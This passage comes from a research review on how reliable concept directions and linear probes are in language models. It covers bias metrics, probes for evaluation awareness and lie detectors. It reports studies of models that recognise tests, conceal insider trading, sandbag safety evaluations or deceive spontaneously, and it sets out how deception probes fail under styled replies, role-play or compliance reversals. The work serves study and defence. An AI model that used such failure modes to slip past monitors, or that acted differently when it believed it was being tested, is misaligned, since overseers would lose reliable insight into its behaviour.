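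### Do biased embeddings make biased applications?

Many auditors cared about embeddings because companies used them in other software. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether a higher WEAT score led to more bias in such software. They made embeddings less or more stereotyped, trained an application on each version, and correlated WEAT scores with application bias across hundreds of models.

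One application identified whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", for instance, "he" is the physician. The bias score was the difference in performance between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and the same sentences with the pronouns swapped. The other application detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Its bias score compared performance on tweets about different groups. The correlation between the bias scores and WEAT was moderately high in a few conditions, but absent or negative in most.

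Embeddings may still affect applications. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) noticed that the two scores often measured different biases. For example, one of the WEAT tests compared mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun sentences were about occupations. When they repeated the experiment with words from each application's test data, they found moderate to high correlations for some measures of application bias, but little or none for others. Random error in either score would also weaken a correlation, and Du and colleagues suggest checking the reliability of the application measures too.

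Results for language models depend on the data in a similar way. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a measure of the gender information inside a model. Earlier researchers had found that this measure correlated strongly with bias in the model's applications, but they had taken both measurements on the same dataset. When the internal measurement came from a different dataset, it explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in application bias. An auditor who wants to predict behaviour from an internal score therefore has to show that the score predicts it for the texts and task in question.

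### What replaced the analogies

By 2019, according to Nissim and colleagues, researchers studying embeddings that change with context had stopped using analogies to look for bias. They extended the association test to whole sentences instead. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes how later benchmarks, such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, moved from vectors to behaviour by checking whether a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a less stereotyped one. Concept directions have since returned in audits that steer language models to expose bias.

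The newer benchmarks also have problems. *Status Association* cites a survey in which methods for reducing bias improved StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs scores but sometimes also changed the model's general language ability. A model that gets worse at telling likely sentences from unlikely ones may show less preference for stereotypes for that reason alone.

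## Does the same concept give the same direction when it is estimated again?

A concept usually gives the same direction when researchers estimate it again from enough new examples of the same kind, but often not when they change the framing, which is the wording added around a task to create the contrast they measure. In one experiment, two directions for a model's representation of being tested had a cosine of 0.9995 when they shared a framing, while directions from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37.

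### Splitting the examples in half

Split-half agreement is the cosine between the directions estimated from two halves of the examples. Averaging it over many random splits makes it depend less on how any one split happens to divide the examples.

Two estimates of even a good direction will not have a cosine of 1, because two finite samples have slightly different averages. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses split-half agreement, the cosine between estimates from two halves of the data, as a realistic ceiling. When two directions might be the same, it compares the cosine between them with the split-half agreement of each.

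Suppose the true difference in means is (3, 0, 0), and the two halves give estimates of (3, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 3). Each estimate has an error of length 3, and the two errors are at right angles, as independent errors tend to be when they are spread over many dimensions. The cosine between the estimates is 9/18, or 0.5.

This understates how reliable the full direction is, because each half uses only half the data. The average of the two is (3, 1.5, 1.5), whose squared error is 4.5 instead of 9. If we drew a second full-sized sample with an error of the same size, the two full directions would have a cosine of 9 / (9 + 4.5), or 0.67. The Spearman–Brown correction gets this figure directly from the split-half agreement r:

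corrected agreement = 2r / (1 + r) = 2 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67.

For n times as much data, the formula is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), which also gave Cronbach's alpha in the previous section. In the example, the full direction has a cosine of 0.82 (the square root of 0.67) with the true direction, meaning the one that an endless supply of similar examples would give. That true direction may still differ from the direction of the concept.

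### How many examples are enough?

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had language models write matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (getting the reward without achieving the goal). Each side (pole) of a pair had 1,000 stories in five languages and ten genres. The researchers computed differences in means from models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and checked how the results depended on the number of stories. The last column of the table applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the cosines in the first row.

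| Stories per pole | AUROC on new stories | Cosine between independent directions | Cosine predicted from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 | – |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 | 0.98 |

The formula predicts the second row almost exactly and slightly underestimates the third. With 500 stories per pole in each half, there is almost no sampling error. With only eight stories per pole, the directions differed considerably from each other but were still good detectors. An error in the direction adds noise to each reading, but the readings can still sort texts well if the concept separates the texts strongly.

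Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, found a similar gap with far fewer examples. They studied sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba with 100 pairs of messages per language, four on each of 25 topics. Each pair had a pleased and an annoyed message on the same topic, such as two reactions to one event. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other 15 to measure agreement. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same half of the data, because shared subject matter could otherwise have made the directions estimated from the two halves look more alike.

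The table shows split-half agreement for the final token of native speakers' messages, with the accuracy of a linear probe at the same layer in brackets. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 (98%) | 0.703 (77%) | 0.101 (63%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 (100%) | 0.762 (81%) | 0.399 (68%) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 (99%) | 0.598 (81%) | 0.185 (63%) |
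| AfroLlama V1 | 0.737 (97%) | 0.589 (87%) | 0.329 (74%) |

The probes predicted sentiment better than chance in every case, even where the difference in means was barely reproducible. For Gemma 4 E2B in Yoruba, the confidence interval for agreement ran from −0.10 to 0.30, so the directions estimated from the two halves may have been unrelated.

Each half contained only about 30 pairs. If the Spearman–Brown formula holds, reaching an agreement of 0.8 in Yoruba would take 6 to 36 times as many pairs, depending on the model. Said and colleagues warn that the formula's assumptions may not hold for hidden states, but the story experiment suggests that they can hold quite well.

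When the researchers divided the topics in other ways, the order of the languages was the same in all 77 comparisons that they could complete. The order also matched how finely the models split words: English averaged about 1.1 tokens per word, Hausa 1.8 to 2.0 and Yoruba 2.6 to 2.9. But three languages are too few to show that the splitting is the cause. Another possible cause is that the models saw less Yoruba in training. The writers could also be a cause, because each language had three writers who covered different topics, so a change of topic was often a change of writer.

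A direction can also be highly reproducible but measure the wrong concept. When Said and colleagues averaged AfroLlama's hidden states over all the tokens of each Yoruba message, the most reproducible layer had an agreement of 0.943. But its "sentiment" direction had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a sentence-length direction estimated by contrasting long and short pairs. They excluded any layer where this absolute cosine reached 0.15, which left no usable layer for AfroLlama on Yoruba with this averaging method.

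### Different vectors, similar scores

Two vectors can agree poorly and still give similar readings. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, studied a reward model, which scores responses so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. They used people's choices between pairs of responses to learn a direction along which preferred responses score higher. They then divided 941 people into two groups and learned a direction from each group.

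The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.372. But their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted the second group's preferences with similar accuracy (67.0 and 67.2 per cent).

A two-number example shows how this can happen. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If the first number varies across texts with a standard deviation of 5, and the second varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the first number dominates the readings along both directions. The two readings then have a correlation of (25 − 1) / (25 + 1), or 0.92. In a different collection of texts, where the two standard deviations are swapped, the correlation is −0.92.

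An auditor who only wants to detect a concept in similar texts can tolerate an unstable vector if its readings are stable. The vector itself matters more for steering, comparing directions, and working with unfamiliar texts.

Probe weights are especially likely to change when they are estimated again. In all 23 combinations of model, language and method that Said and colleagues could compare, the difference in means had higher split-half agreement than the weights of a logistic regression probe. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, agreement was 0.858 for the difference in means and 0.516 for the probe weights. The comparison somewhat favored the difference in means, because they had chosen the layers to suit it.

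### Six ways to announce a test

All the checks so far repeat the measurement with the same kind of examples. Researchers also have to choose how to word the contrast, and many wordings may seem equally reasonable.

This choice has caused trouble in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test could behave better during it than elsewhere. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that would reveal this recognition. One of their datasets has questions such as whether the model knows it is being evaluated, each followed once by "yes" and once by "no". They took the difference in means between the two answers and tested it on texts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, drawn from either tests or real use.

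Directions built from six datasets, each taken at its best layer, had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829 on the same model and test texts, so the choice of dataset made a large difference.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested the effect of wording more systematically. He wrote six evaluation framings, which present a task as an evaluation, and six deployment framings, which present it as ordinary use. One evaluation framing describes a trial in which human supervisors are watching the session, and one deployment framing describes a private chat that nobody will record or grade. Noël paired every evaluation framing with every deployment framing, which gave 36 pairs. For each pair, he wrapped both framings around identical tasks and computed the difference in means.

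Across ten models from four families, two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had an average cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using only the last token instead of averaging over all tokens gave similar cosines of 0.98 and 0.35.

A cosine of 0.37 is far above what unrelated directions would give, so the framings share something. Noël attributes 27 per cent of the variation in the directions to a part common to all framings, 40 per cent to the evaluation framing and 32 per cent to the deployment framing. Of the 35 other directions that any one direction can be compared with, five use the same evaluation framing and five the same deployment framing. The shares therefore give an expected average cosine of 0.273 + 0.399/7 + 0.315/7, or 0.375, which explains the observed average. Two directions with neither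 framing in common would have a cosine of only about 0.27.

Scherbakov and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They presented their stories in five formats, for example as plain text or as an assistant's reply, and the resulting directions had average cosines of about 0.92 to 0.97. But both stories in a pair had the same format, so the format's effect mostly cancelled in the subtraction. Noël's framings create the contrast between the two sides, so their effects cannot cancel. For the same reason, Scherbakov and colleagues treat a direction as belonging to a pair of opposites rather than to one concept. "Honesty" contrasted with "deception" may give a different direction from "honesty" contrasted with "tact".

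The direction can also depend on which language model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting texts for six concepts, then compared the directions that the two sets of texts produced in the reward model.

| Concept | Cosine between the two writers' directions | Split-half agreement for each writer |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.248 | 0.850 and 0.945 |
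| Confidence | 0.758 | 0.972 and 0.952 |
| Fluency | 0.775 | 0.971 and 0.942 |
| Diversity | 0.831 | 0.956 and 0.986 |
| Formatting | 0.930 | 0.990 and 0.981 |
| Creativity | 0.953 | 0.961 and 0.981 |

For repetition, both writers' texts looked correct but gave partly opposite directions. Split-half agreement did not reveal this because it only compared texts by the same writer. Scherbakov and colleagues also used two writers, and directions from one writer's stories sorted the other's with an AUROC of at least 0.993. Their stories covered more languages and genres, which may have helped, but an AUROC can be high even when the directions differ.

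### Do larger models score higher?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used these directions to compare 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, following the method of Nguyen and colleagues. They concluded that evaluation awareness increases predictably with model size. They excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the main analysis because those models did not fit the pattern and earlier work suggested they had seen some benchmarks in training.

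Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, including six from the Qwen 2.5 family, and found no consistent relationship between model size and AUROC. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.660 and then 0.586 as the models grew. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and then partly recovered.

Noël could produce either trend by changing only the framing. His score for a model is the farthest its AUROC gets from 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.2 means the AUROC at that layer was 0.7 or 0.3. The table shows scores for four Qwen2.5 models, and all three rows use the evaluation framing about watching supervisors.

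| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative. A researcher who tried only one pair would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with size if it was the first pair, or shrinks if it was the third.

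Correlations over four points can be extreme by chance, so their range alone proves little. Noël randomly split the test texts into halves and calculated each framing pair's slope, the change in score with log size, in each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, which the Spearman–Brown correction raises to 2 × 0.776 / 1.776, or 0.874, for the full set. The slopes for a given framing on these four models are therefore mostly reproducible, and not just noise from the choice of test texts.

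He then repeated the experiment on two other series of models. The correlations again had both signs, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999 for six Qwen3 models and from −0.843 to +0.995 for four OLMo-2 models. However, 67 per cent of the framing pairs in Qwen3 and 83 per cent in OLMo-2 gave a positive correlation. Scores may have some tendency to rise with model size that a single framing can fail to show.

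### Why more framings help and more texts do not

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on choices such as which questions to ask or who marks the answers. Each such choice is called a facet. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the things being compared, from each facet, and from interactions between them.

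Suppose two models get these scores:

| Framing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Moving from framing 1 to framing 2 adds 0.10 to both scores. This makes the level of a score hard to interpret, but B still scores higher than A by the same margin. Framing 3 reverses their order, so model and framing interact. Only interactions affect a ranking, so the theory has one coefficient, Eρ², for rankings and a stricter one, Φ, for absolute levels. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) uses the same two coefficients for automated essay scoring.

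If a researcher averages over k framings and n blocks of texts, the ranking coefficient is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)).

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw is the variance from the interaction of model and framing, σ²_mi is the variance from the interaction of model and texts, and σ²_res is the residual variance. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and is high when differences between models are large compared with the interactions. Adding framings shrinks the second term of the denominator, and adding texts shrinks the third.

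In the four Qwen2.5 models, the interaction with framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction with texts. The model itself accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in scores. If we set the variance between models to 1 and work back from Noël's published coefficients, the interactions come to roughly 46 for framings and 3.4 for texts, with 4.5 left over. These values give:

| Framings (k) | Blocks of texts (n) | Eρ² |
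|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.020 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.021 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.14 |
| unlimited | 4 | 0.54 |

With one framing, even unlimited texts leave the coefficient close to zero, because adding texts does not reduce the 46 in the denominator. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives 0.80, a common standard, as the minimum for decisions about individuals. With four blocks of texts, the coefficient stays below 0.80 here regardless of the number of framings.

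Noël nevertheless recommends about nine framings, because he assumes that the models differ more than he measured. The scores that other researchers had published for these four models had a range of 0.102, while his own, averaged over all framings, had a range of only 0.023. If the larger range reflects real differences, the variance between models is about (0.102/0.023)², or 20, times as large as he measured. If we leave out the small terms for texts, we need 20 / (20 + 46/k) = 0.80, so 46/k = 5 and k is about 9. Including those terms in this rough calculation would raise k to 11 or 12. Noël got 10 using the variances he measured in the OLMo-2 models, which didn't require this assumption.

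The figure of nine is also too low, because the calculation treats the 36 pairs as unrelated. When Noël treated evaluation and deployment framings as separate facets, meeting the same standard required 56 evaluation framings.

A coefficient can be low because the models being compared hardly differ, even if the instrument is fairly accurate. A thermometer with an error of one degree is good enough for comparing ovens but nearly useless for comparing healthy people, whose temperatures are very similar. Noël's four Qwen2.5 models may be alike in how they represent tests. In OLMo-2, differences between models accounted for 13.1 per cent of the variance, and the ranking coefficient for one framing was 0.263, much higher than 0.018 but still far below 0.80.

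Estimates from so few models are also imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to the safety behaviour of five models across four benchmarks and four kinds of software setup. The coefficient was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879.

Technical choices also matter. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring program, all consistent with the published descriptions but different in details such as which layers to include, whether to drop blank tokens, and how to encode line breaks. These differences accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other component in that analysis. Chaudhary and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect on GPT-OSS-20B when they tried three chat templates (the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's). The default template gave a much higher AUROC than the other two.

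### What a direction without content scores

Even a meaningless direction gets a score above zero from this method. Such a direction is unlikely to have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and the method counts any deviation above or below 0.5 as success, then keeps the best score from 24 to 36 layers. The choice of texts inflates the score further, because texts from tests and texts from real use also differ in format, so many directions separate them to some extent.

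To find out how high such a score can be, Noël calculated the difference between the "yes" and "no" hidden states for each question in Manek's released set. He then reversed the sign of a random selection of these differences before averaging them all. The resulting direction comes from the same questions and procedure, but it no longer points consistently from "no" to "yes". He repeated this 200 times for each of the four Qwen2.5 models.

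Manek's released program can lay out the prompts in two ways, and there is no record of which one produced the published results, so Noël tried both. The average content-free score was between 70 and 116 per cent of the published score. For the 0.5B model, the content-free average was 0.148 with one layout and 0.206 with the other, compared with a published score of 0.211. For the 7B model, the content-free average was above the published score of 0.190 with both layouts.

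A published score was at least two standard deviations above the content-free average for one model with the first layout and for two others with the second. No model reached that threshold with both layouts. Most of these scores are therefore weak evidence that the models have a representation of being tested, though the models may still have one.

### Which published results hold up?

Chaudhary and colleagues reported that scores increase with model size, and this relationship held after the one correction that Noël could apply. He estimated how much of each score came from choosing the best layer and subtracted it. The correlation between score and size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561, because the correction was nearly the same for small and large models. He did not run the content-free test, which would have required the study's question set and access to all 15 models. He also found two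 released score files in which the axes for layers and texts appear to be swapped. The sign of the published relationship depends on which arrangement the researchers intended, so the result isn't secure yet.

Manek also reported that the layer with the highest AUROC moves from late in small models to early in larger ones. When Noël resampled the texts, the position of the best layer typically varied across 26 per cent of the model's depth, and across 83 per cent in the worst case. Several layers score almost equally well, so small differences in the texts can change which one scores highest. The shift with model size may be real, but the best layer's position is too unstable to establish it.

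Noël's conclusions are limited too, because his main estimates rest on four small models from one family, and the largest model in his later tests has 32 billion parameters. The share of variance due to framing also depends on how varied his 12 framings are, and other researchers might write more similar ones.

His framings may also exaggerate the problem for the published studies. Each framing is a paragraph that stays the same for every task, and a single task is enough to recover its direction with a cosine of 0.99. The wording in Manek's question set varies from item to item. One item gives a cosine of only 0.14, but the directions from two halves of the set have a cosine of 0.93. Directions from that set already average over some differences in wording. However, its questions all have yes-or-no answers, and Nguyen and colleagues found, using six datasets, that changing the dataset also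 matters in a 70-billion-parameter model.

A single framing may be enough to compare versions of one model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) estimated directions in the Olmo3 models, whose developers released copies from several stages of training. It used 16 pairs of prompts that announce either a real user or an AI evaluator. The directions from the three later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the base model's direction. The hidden states remain roughly comparable because each stage continues from an earlier one, and the framing was the same throughout, so it can't explain the change. Another framing might show a larger or smaller change.

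## Does a direction read its concept or something that accompanies it?

A direction often reads something that accompanied its concept in the training examples, such as the style of a reply or the instruction that produced it. Lie detectors are the best-studied case. Some have AUROCs above 0.96 on elaborate test scenarios. But when a wrong answer follows the model's instructions and the right one breaks them, nearly all the older detectors that researchers have checked rate the wrong answer as more honest. Training on examples that separate lying from what usually accompanies it helps a lot, but no detector in these studies works for every kind of lie.

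### How a companion takes over

Suppose the first number in a hidden state is 1 for a false reply and 0 for a true one, and the second is 2 if the reply breaks an instruction and 0 if it complies. In the training data, every false reply breaks an instruction to be honest, so false replies are at (1, 2) and true replies are at (0, 0). The difference in means, (1, 2), separates the two groups perfectly.

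Now we test the direction on a lie that follows instructions, at (1, 0), and a true reply that breaks one, at (0, 2). The readings are 1 for the lie and 4 for the true reply, so the AUROC is 0. If we add these two examples to the training data, the averages become (1, 1) for lies and (0, 1) for true replies, so the difference in means becomes (1, 0), which has no component for breaking instructions.

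Testing a probe on a new subject does not always show whether it detects the concept or something that accompanies it. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on questions from one field, such as geography, and tested it on others, such as science. But every lie prompt used the same "fiction game" template and every honest prompt was a short, direct question, so the probe could have detected the template rather than the lie in every field.

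The words of a reply can also be enough to tell lies from honest replies. Liars' Bench is a collection of lies and honest replies written by four open models. One part includes replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometry of Lies* that 125 of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B in this part were such denials. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916, without using any hidden states.

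### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang introduced the standard check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the hidden states and how much from the probe's own ability to memorise. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model.

In the control task, every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always have tag 7 and "dog" tag 31. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

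| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the neural network can memorise almost anything, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Probing ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than probing its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because the word is easier to recognise there.

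*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task hardly resembles language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag.

A control task's random tags are unrelated to style, length or instructions, so the task can't show auditors that a probe relies on one of these. A "sycophancy" probe that detects only politeness could still be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

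A control for a known companion of a concept has to preserve the link between that companion and the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning help it recover an answer when researchers insert them elsewhere. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. An auditor could likewise shuffle "lie" and "honest" labels among replies of the same length or style, but this tests only for companions the auditor has thought of.

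### From instructed lies to insider trading

Many recent tests of deception probes start from a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team gave the model each simple factual statement twice, once after a system prompt telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic regression probe to tell from the hidden states which prompt preceded the statement.

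Both sides of a pair contain the same statement, so the probe can't use its wording to tell them apart. The researchers also left out the last five tokens, so the probe might get the hidden states for "The blue whale is the" but not for the words that make the sentence true or false. It therefore has to use whatever the system prompt changed in the hidden states.

The probe was trained on a contrast built from facts about whales, but it transferred impressively well to much more complicated test scenarios. In one, the model conceals insider trading, and in another it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation (known as sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on datasets such as these.

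However, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and researchers later found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. A deceptive system prompt may also change a model's tone, its willingness to invent things and how it responds to instructions. A probe trained on replies with and without such a prompt can rely on any of these changes instead of deception itself.

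### Can a probe see through a role?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 replies from three models. The models played 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For each question, the researchers also collected the correct answer that the model gives as an ordinary assistant.

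In the first test, each reply follows the system prompt that produced it, so all the false replies come after a character prompt and all the true ones after the assistant prompt. A probe can therefore separate them by detecting which prompt was used. In the second test, the researchers put both the true and false replies after the character prompt.

Three further tests each reverse a property that may accompany truth. The first makes the model more likely to give the false answer than the true one by showing it examples in which false answers earn points. The second gives the model a character who privately holds the false belief. The third makes the true answer break a formatting rule. For example, if the question is 7 + 6 and the answer must be in square brackets, the candidates are "(13)" and "[11]".

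The table gives AUROCs for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The eight older probes have nine rows because von Klinski and colleagues also adapted one of them to chats.

| What the probe was trained on | Own prompt | Shared character prompt | Likelihood reversed | Character's belief reversed | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
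| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction, principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest or dishonest instruction, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
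| Honest and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the last column, all but one of the older probes give the higher score to the wrong sum in the right brackets, as in the toy example. The exception scores 0.956 there but ranks most true answers below false ones in two other columns, so it is no more trustworthy than the others.

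The character tests depend on a debatable definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues call a reply a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But a model that plays a flat-earther at the user's request isn't obviously deceiving anyone, and a probe that follows the character's beliefs may be measuring a reasonable notion of sincerity. The researchers answer that the user reads the same falsehoods either way. The compliance test avoids this problem because it involves no character and the correct answer, that 7 + 6 is 13, isn't in dispute.

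Their new probe is also a simple logistic regression. Its training data combines true and false statements with questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly. Lying follows the instruction in those examples, so truth no longer correlates with compliance. The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the training data was designed to remove those correlations. The score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. Other correlations probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

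### The instruction matters more than the facts

Natarajan and colleagues measured which choices in Goldowsky-Dill's method matter most. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of honest and deceptive instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer, 2.5 per cent for the statements and 0.6 per cent for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0 per cent. Noël's framings had a similarly large effect on the direction for evaluation awareness.

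They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and compared the resulting probes on ten datasets.

| Probe | Average AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction pair | 0.689 | – |
| Best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best type of deception for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The larger gain is an upper limit, because they picked the best type for each dataset after seeing the results, and the best of 16 scores will be partly luck. When they picked the best type on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. On test data they generated for each type, the matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases and was among the top three in eight. Knowing the type in advance therefore helps, but an auditor shouldn't expect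 the full gain of 0.108.

Probes for six of the 16 types (white lies, exaggeration, evasion, forgery, tricks and false alarms) are also close to being the same detector, since their scores had an average correlation of 0.85.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes read the *intent* to deceive, but in one of their examples the original probe may be reading compliance again. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and an executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX. The truthful answer defies those orders, and the probe flags it as deceptive.

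*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tests this more directly. Kumar told Gemma 3 models to give false answers, but they answered correctly in 29 to 41 per cent of cases. His probe did not distinguish these correct answers from the false ones. In the 4B model, its AUROC was 0.998 for the false answers and 0.999 for the correct ones. The probe therefore reads the effect of the deceptive prompt, which could be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the prompt's wording. This does not show an auditor whether a particular reply is false.

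### Talk like a pirate

Kumar also asked the models to reply in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and Shakespeare. On plain replies, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. On styled replies, the average AUROC fell to 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. Larger models follow style instructions more closely, which may be why probes did worst on the largest one.

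Kumar then added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Most of the 27B model's improvement, from 0.485 in the first experiment, came from using a different layer. At the new layer, a probe trained only on plain replies already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Adding the varied replies raised that to 0.983, which is still a useful gain.

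### Lies that nobody asked for

Researchers trained all these probes on lies they had instructed models to tell, but auditors worry more about lies that a model tells without instruction. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, and others only gave it a reason to. Another language model labelled the replies to the second kind of prompt as honest or deceptive.

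| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The directions for spontaneous and instructed lies had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, so they are related but clearly different. Probes trained on spontaneous lies performed almost as well on instructed ones, but probes trained on instructed lies transferred less well to spontaneous ones, possibly because an explicit order to lie gives a probe an easy cue that is missing from spontaneous lies.

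Transfer was much worse when the probe had to classify the type of lie. After training on instructed lies, it correctly identified 99.5 per cent of honest spontaneous replies but only 16 per cent of fabrications and 39 per cent of omissions. A language model wrote the scenarios, and their realism is unconfirmed, so the 0.918 result may not hold for lies in ordinary use.

### Three explanations for failure

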